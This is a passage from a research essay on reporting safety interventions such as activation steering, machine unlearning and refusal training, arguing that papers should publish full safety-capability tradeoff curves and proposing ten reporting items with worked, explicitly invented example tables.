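*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering coefficients from 1 to 20 on many personality traits and writing styles. As the coefficient rose, the target trait typically grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then faded, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell throughout. Coefficients past the peak therefore give both a weaker trait and worse answers than the peak does, and researchers who tested only a strong coefficient could conclude that steering doesn't work. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested a single strength, and its researchers say they don't know whether a weaker one would have preserved more accuracy.

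A table of each method's best results can rank methods differently from their tradeoff curves. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) plots how strongly an answer expresses an emotion against the answer's quality. Of two older methods, PCA has a curve well below CAA's but scores higher in the paper's table. The table uses the best steering coefficient for each of seven emotions, and PCA gains more from this separate tuning because its best coefficient varies more between emotions. PCA therefore suits a developer who will tune the coefficient for every emotion, while CAA is better for using a single coefficient throughout.

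Raj ran the most careful of these studies, steering four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the coefficient that changed the behaviour most without losing more than a set number of points on any of three general benchmarks. The loss had to stay within the limit even at the pessimistic end of its 95% confidence interval. If no coefficient qualified, Raj left the model unsteered. Raj then fixed these choices and repeated the behaviour and benchmark tests on new questions.

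| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable coefficient | Still within the limit, and still effective, on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The average change in behaviour was almost the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the first ones (0.125). Most failures came from the capability limit, and Raj acknowledges that many of them may be noise when the limit is 1 point. Suppose that steering changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse. The average loss is zero, but the confidence interval extends about 1 point either side of the estimate, so the setting would fail a 1-point limit about half the time. Testing against a limit that strict therefore requires more questions.

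The limits also covered only the three benchmarks Raj measured. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not among them, fell by 10 points on average. Because the test had only 64 problems, the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The behaviour axis had a similar weakness because it was based on multiple-choice questions. When the models wrote freely, steering towards refusal gave a slightly lower refusal score than no steering (2.51 against 2.62 on a scale from 0 to 4).

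The tradeoff curve for one behaviour is a poor guide to the curve for another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered a 70-billion-parameter model towards honesty and towards compassion. One method, at its chosen coefficient, lowered the model's MMLU score by about 16 points for honesty but only 4 for compassion. Another method kept the score within about 3 points of the unsteered model's for both behaviours at every coefficient tested.

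### Reporting before and after mitigation

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, makes a related proposal. Companies would test two versions of each model for dangerous capabilities, one that refuses nothing and one with all its safeguards. The first test estimates the harm if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model, and the second shows how well the safeguards work. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published both results. The main exception was OpenAI's report on its o1 model.

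*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) tests the idea on four models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used accuracy on the WMDP chemistry questions as a substitute. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
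| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish GPT-4o from o1. Nor does compliance alone distinguish o1 from Gemini, although a failure of o1's safeguards would probably be more dangerous than a failure of Gemini's. This information also helps a developer choose a cutoff, because the harm from a missed request depends on what the model could do with it.

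The proposal supplies the two endpoints of a tradeoff curve, the untouched model and the released one. It would also need to include retention at both endpoints, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect compliance score. Even then, the endpoints can mislead. If Zbib and colleagues had published only the original ALLaM and the version trained with 30% refusals, readers would have seen refusals of harmful prompts rise by 8.5 points and refusals of harmless ones by 8.7. They would probably have concluded that each gain in safety brings a roughly equal loss of usefulness. But the version trained with 5% refusals achieved 6.2 of those 8.5 points while refusing fewer harmless prompts than the original.

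## What a safety intervention paper should report

A developer choosing a setting for an intervention needs results from before and after the intervention, and also from the settings in between. The ten items below are a proposal for what authors should publish. Existing checklists and toolkits cover some of them.

### What venues and toolkits already ask for

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist. Two of the questions are whether the paper gives all the training settings and explains how the researchers chose them, and whether it reports suitable error bars. Authors can truthfully answer yes to both when they report only one operating point per method, as they did for the unlearning experiments in *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026). They may also answer no and give a reason. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*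 (2025) omits error bars on the grounds that the standard deviation was very small. Readers still need the number, because even a small deviation matters if the gap between two methods is also small.

The reporting requirements in the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) include declaring thresholds and budgets in advance, recording uncertainty, listing compute and running time separately from test results, and distinguishing tests that a model failed from tests that nobody ran. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) recommends giving every method the same number of training steps and running time, and publishing intermediate results as well as final ones. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", recommends comparing a model's usefulness with that of a reference model that was never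 trained on the data to be forgotten, and stating which tradeoffs are considered acceptable. Intermediate results provide part of a tradeoff curve, but none of these recommendations would require authors to cover the full range of intervention strengths.

OpenUnlearning, a toolkit from Dorna and colleagues, makes a curve fairly easy to produce because users put the settings in a configuration file and start a run with one command. Dorna and colleagues' own comparison still lists one configuration per method, and they note that the field has no standard for which measures to use when selecting a model and which to save for the final evaluation. Chen and colleagues built a similar toolkit for models that handle images and text, and tuned and tested ten methods consistently. Both toolkits make comparisons fairer, but their users can still report only one point.

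### The ten items

1. Name the strength setting and list every value tried, including runs that failed. Otherwise readers can't tell a poor method from a good one at the wrong strength.
2. Include the untouched model and a setting strong enough to break the model or to stop removing anything more. These endpoints show how much there was to remove and how close the recommended setting is to collapse.
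3. Print the raw scores on every axis in a table, along with the score for guessing, and not only in a plot. Readers can then rescale the axes, apply their own weights and check any summary number.
4. Give separate retention curves for general and adjacent knowledge. A broad exam can hide serious damage close to the target.
5. Tune rival methods with the same computing budget and the same selection rule, and publish the ranges searched. A new method can otherwise win only because its inventors tried harder with it.
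6. Compare removal at several levels of retention, using the same levels for every method, and say which methods could not reach them. A single level can favour either method when two curves cross.
7. If an area summarises the curve, fix its range before the experiment and give the reason. The range can decide the winner.
8. State the recommended setting, the rule that selected it and the data used for the choice. Readers need all three to judge how much luck contributed.
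9. Repeat the important runs with new random seeds. Give the number of runs, and say whether each error range is a standard deviation or a standard error.
10. Report the computing used to tune, train and test each method. This shows whether the comparison was fair and what it would take to repeat it.

An experiment by Shkabrii and colleagues shows how much the fourth item can matter. They taught a small model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them. Two methods, RMU and PINT, both brought accuracy on those occupations close to guessing. Accuracy on the same people's university subjects stayed at 97% with PINT but fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, and tuning RMU further didn't close the gap. A general exam could not have revealed this difference because it has no questions about these people.

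The fifth item specifies compute because methods given the same number of runs can use different amounts of it. On the BBC news articles in MUSE, a training run took Shkabrii and colleagues 23 minutes with gradient ascent and 81 minutes with NPO. Ten runs of each would give NPO more than three times as much training time, while equal training time would let researchers try more settings for gradient ascent. Authors should state which budget they equalised, because either choice gives one method an advantage.

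For the eighth item, the right data for tuning depend on what the developer wants to remove. Dorna and colleagues argue that developers may tune on the forget set in TOFU and MUSE, because it contains the exact material they have to erase. That seems right when the forget set is the whole target, such as one person's records. The WMDP questions, however, are only a sample of a much larger body of hazardous knowledge, so the final test needs questions that weren't used for tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* tunes every method on training results alone, so its test questions play no part in tuning.

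### Three tiers by cost

It would be unreasonable to require as many points from a pretraining experiment as from a steering coefficient. The numbers in this table are suggestions.

| When the strength changes | Minimum curve | What to repeat with new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| After training | About 20 values, most of them where the curve is steep | The whole procedure, at least three times |
| During fine-tuning | Saved checkpoints from about nine runs per method | The runs that supply the best tradeoffs |
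| During pretraining | Checkpoints from one run per method, or a sweep on small models and one large run | The small runs |

The first tier covers steering coefficients, classifier cutoffs and methods such as SCALPEL. For a classifier, authors can report results at every cutoff. *Neuralyzing the Trace* is a good model for the other methods. It plots several measures of forgetting against several measures of retention and shades the range across five runs. It falls short on the sixth item because it plots RMU and GradDiff as single points, so readers can't compare those methods at several levels of retention.

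Shkabrii and colleagues' test with random noise offers a practical design for fine-tuning. They ran most methods with each combination of three learning rates and three values of one other setting, ran gradient ascent with nine learning rates, and used several checkpoints from every run. They used only one random seed, but they could have repeated just the runs on each frontier with new seeds, which takes much less computing than repeating the entire search.

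The third tier accepts weaker evidence that is more feasible to collect. Checkpoints like those from the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues allow a comparison at equal general ability, but they can't show what a stricter filter would do. A sweep on small models can show this, but the curve may shift with model size. Shilov and colleagues found that less unlabelled Spanish leaked into the parameters meant for English as their models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering also becomes more effective with more compute. A sweep on small models may therefore make both methods look worse than they would at full size.

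One large run beside the small sweep shows roughly how far the curve moves as models get larger. Larger models have lower losses on everything, so authors should plot each filtered model relative to an unfiltered one of the same size. If the large model lies well off the small models' curve, readers shouldn't use that curve to pick a threshold for the large model.

### The standard filled in for methods A and B

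A paper comparing the invented methods A and B might publish the results below. The removal and general retention figures are the same as before. The raw scores, adjacent knowledge results, errors and compute figures are new and also invented. All three tests have four answer choices per question, so guessing scores 25% on average. The percentages removed and lost are shares of the original model's score above 25%. The strength setting, λ, is the weight on forgetting.

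| Method | λ | Hazardous score | Removed | General score | Lost | Adjacent score | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untouched* | 0 | 65.0 | 0% | 75.0 | 0% | 65 | 0% |
| A | 1 | 53.0 | 30% | 74.5 | 1% | 64 | 2.5% |
| A | 2 | 43.0 | 55% | 73.5 | 3% | 61 | 10% |
| A | 4 | 37.0 | 70% | 72.0 | 6% | 57 | 20% |
| A | 8 | 33.0 | 80% | 69.0 | 12% | 51 | 35% |
| A | 16 | 29.0 | 90% | 62.5 | 25% | 41 | 60% |
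| B | 1 | 61.0 | 10% | 74.5 | 1% | 64 | 2.5% |
| B | 2 | 51.0 | 35% | 73.5 | 3% | 63 | 5% |
| B | 4 | 35.0 | 75% | 72.0 | 6% | 61 | 10% |
| B | 8 | 28.2 | 92% | 69.0 | 12% | 55 | 25% |
| B | 16 | 26.2 | 97% | 62.5 | 25% | 45 | 50% |

The results paragraph could read like this:

> At a general loss of 3%, A removes 55% of the hazardous knowledge and B removes 35%. At 12%, A removes 80% and B removes 92%. Each removal figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so B's 5-point lead at a loss of 6% could be due to chance. At an adjacent loss of 10%, A removes 55% and B removes 75%. Mean removal over general losses from 0 to 12% is 61.5% for A and 59.7% for B, a difference too small to show which method is better over that range. The study plan set the range before the first run, because the developer would not release a model with a general loss above 12%. The recommended setting is B at λ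 = 8, which removed the most hazardous knowledge within that limit on a separate set of questions. Each method had 25 runs of about 50 minutes on one graphics processor: ten to choose a learning rate, and three seeds at each of five strengths.

Combining the two standard errors shows which differences between A and B "could be due to chance." The difference has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, so its 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either way. The 20-point gap at a 3% loss and the 12-point gap at a 12% loss are both well above 5.5 points.

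Neither original paper reported the figures in the last column. Judged by general ability alone, A is the better choice for a developer who can give up only 3%. But at that setting A also loses 10% of adjacent knowledge. For the same adjacent loss, B can remove 20 points more, although it loses 6% of general ability. A company that serves biologists might therefore prefer B, but it should probably avoid the recommended setting, which loses a quarter of the adjacent knowledge.

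### Cost

Measuring tradeoff curves should be practical for fine-tuning on models of up to about 7 billion parameters, though most researchers will probably object first to the compute required. The large search by Shkabrii and colleagues averaged about 50 minutes per setting on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, 12 settings for each of seven methods would take about 70 hours on one processor, or less than a day on four.

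Much of the computing also goes into the search for good settings, which a paper reporting single points needs too. *Neuralyzing the Trace* describes 21 searches, each taking 4 to 24 hours on one processor, for a total of between 130 and 500 hours. Reporting only the best point for each method would have required much the same searches and discarded most of the results.

Testing saved checkpoints can take longer than training. In the noise experiment, training PINT took about 20 minutes per run, but testing each checkpoint took over 10 minutes. The timings imply 200 training steps, so testing every 25 steps gives eight checkpoints and about 84 minutes of testing. Authors can reduce this by using quick tests along the whole curve and saving slow ones for the recommended setting and its two neighbours. *ShadowBench* already limits its most expensive tests to one selected checkpoint per method.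 Adding the neighbours would triple the number of those tests, but it would show whether a slightly gentler setting leaks much more.

This reply only partly applies to very large models. Even Shkabrii and colleagues, who traced full curves for smaller models on eight benchmarks, report a single setting for their 70-billion-parameter model. At that setting, PINT lowered the model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, and its MMLU score by only 0.2 points. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to other settings. Tests in which people try to break a safeguard are also hard to repeat at 20 strengths. In these cases, authors can publish a curve from a smaller model or a test that is easier to repeat, and state clearly that the large model or the human test covers only one point.

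### Space

A curve fits in a short appendix table, so lack of space is a weak objection to reporting one. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) includes such a table, with results at each learning rate for a 3-billion-parameter model trained to forget the *Challenger* disaster. These are some of its columns for two methods.

| Method | Learning rate | Forget score | Retain score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
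| *Original model* | – | 100.0 | 51.1 | 58.0 |
| GradDiff | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.0 | 45.8 | 57.4 |
| GradDiff | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 | 43.8 | 57.0 |
| GradDiff | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0 | 41.4 | 56.6 |
| GradDiff | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0 | 39.7 | 55.7 |
| JensUn | 20 × 10⁻⁷ | 96.0 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| JensUn | 40 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0 | 46.3 | 58.5 |

Seven rows are enough to show that raising GradDiff's learning rate above 5 × 10⁻⁷ removes nothing more and only does more damage. The table doesn't show what a moderate setting would do for JensUn, whose forget score falls from 96 to 0 between two neighbouring learning rates. A reader who saw only the last row would know that JensUn works well at that rate, but not that half that rate removes almost nothing.

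### Readers who want a ranking

A reader with an afternoon to pick a method may not want to study eleven rows. If one method's curve is above the others throughout, authors can say so, and the reporting standard makes the claim more convincing. If the curves cross, authors can rank the methods separately for each range, for example by saying that A removes more at general losses below about 5% and B removes more above that. Such a ranking is short enough for an abstract.

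A leaderboard is harder because it needs one order for all readers. Its maintainers could rank methods at one stated level of retention and link to the curves, or publish an average area alongside every frontier, as Shkabrii and colleagues do. Either ranking still depends on a choice that some readers would make differently. These options therefore solve only part of the problem, since there may be no accurate short summary of several methods and two kinds of retention.

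### New ways to flatter a method

Authors who follow the standard still choose the retention levels, the range over which any area under the curve is calculated, and the questions that count as adjacent knowledge. Each choice could favour their own method. The main safeguard is the table of raw scores, which readers can use to try other choices.

Khan and colleagues, for example, report that GraphSU leaked least under every perplexity cap from 5 to 50 on GPT-2 Medium. This is much better than reporting one cap, but the range starts at a point that favors GraphSU. In one of their three deletion tests, GraphSU's perplexity was 4.94, so a cap of 4.9 would have excluded it. Readers can see this because Khan and colleagues also list the frontier without a cap. Most would still choose GraphSU, since it leaked 54.60% in that test and the best alternative leaked 96.25%.

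The raw scores protect strongly against a flattering range, but only partly against other choices. They can't show which settings researchers tried and left out, or which adjacent questions they discarded after seeing the answers. A dated public plan would help with both. Plans have to allow for surprises, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* shows a good way to handle one. Its researchers replaced the selected training length for GradDiff by hand, explained why, and made the same change for every model and seed. Benchmark maintainers could limit these choices further by setting the same retention levels and adjacent questions for everyone.

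### Checklists that authors endorse and then ignore

This objection has the most evidence. Depression screening studies adequately reported only about a third of the STARD items, and Nassar and colleagues found that just 7 of 106 adequately reported their accuracy estimates with the uncertainty. Compliance with a new AI safety checklist could easily be just as poor. But Nassar and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which reporting guidelines made papers more complete, so poor compliance doesn't mean that guidelines have no effect.

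The STARD form from the EQUATOR Network is harder to ignore than a simple checklist because it has a column where authors state where in the paper each item appears, or why they left it out. A reviewer can check that faster than a bare "yes". Toolkits could also write the full table to a file after every search, so that following the standard would take less effort than departing from it. Journals and conferences would still have to require the file, and authors who don't use the toolkit would have to produce it themselves. The reply to this objection is the weakest of the five because it depends on people who have no obligation to act.

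If reviewers can enforce only one item, it should be the table of raw scores at every setting tested. With that table, readers can compare methods at matched retention, calculate the area under the curve over any range the tests cover, and choose their own operating point. They can't do any of this from a plot with one point per method, even if the choice of points is well explained.
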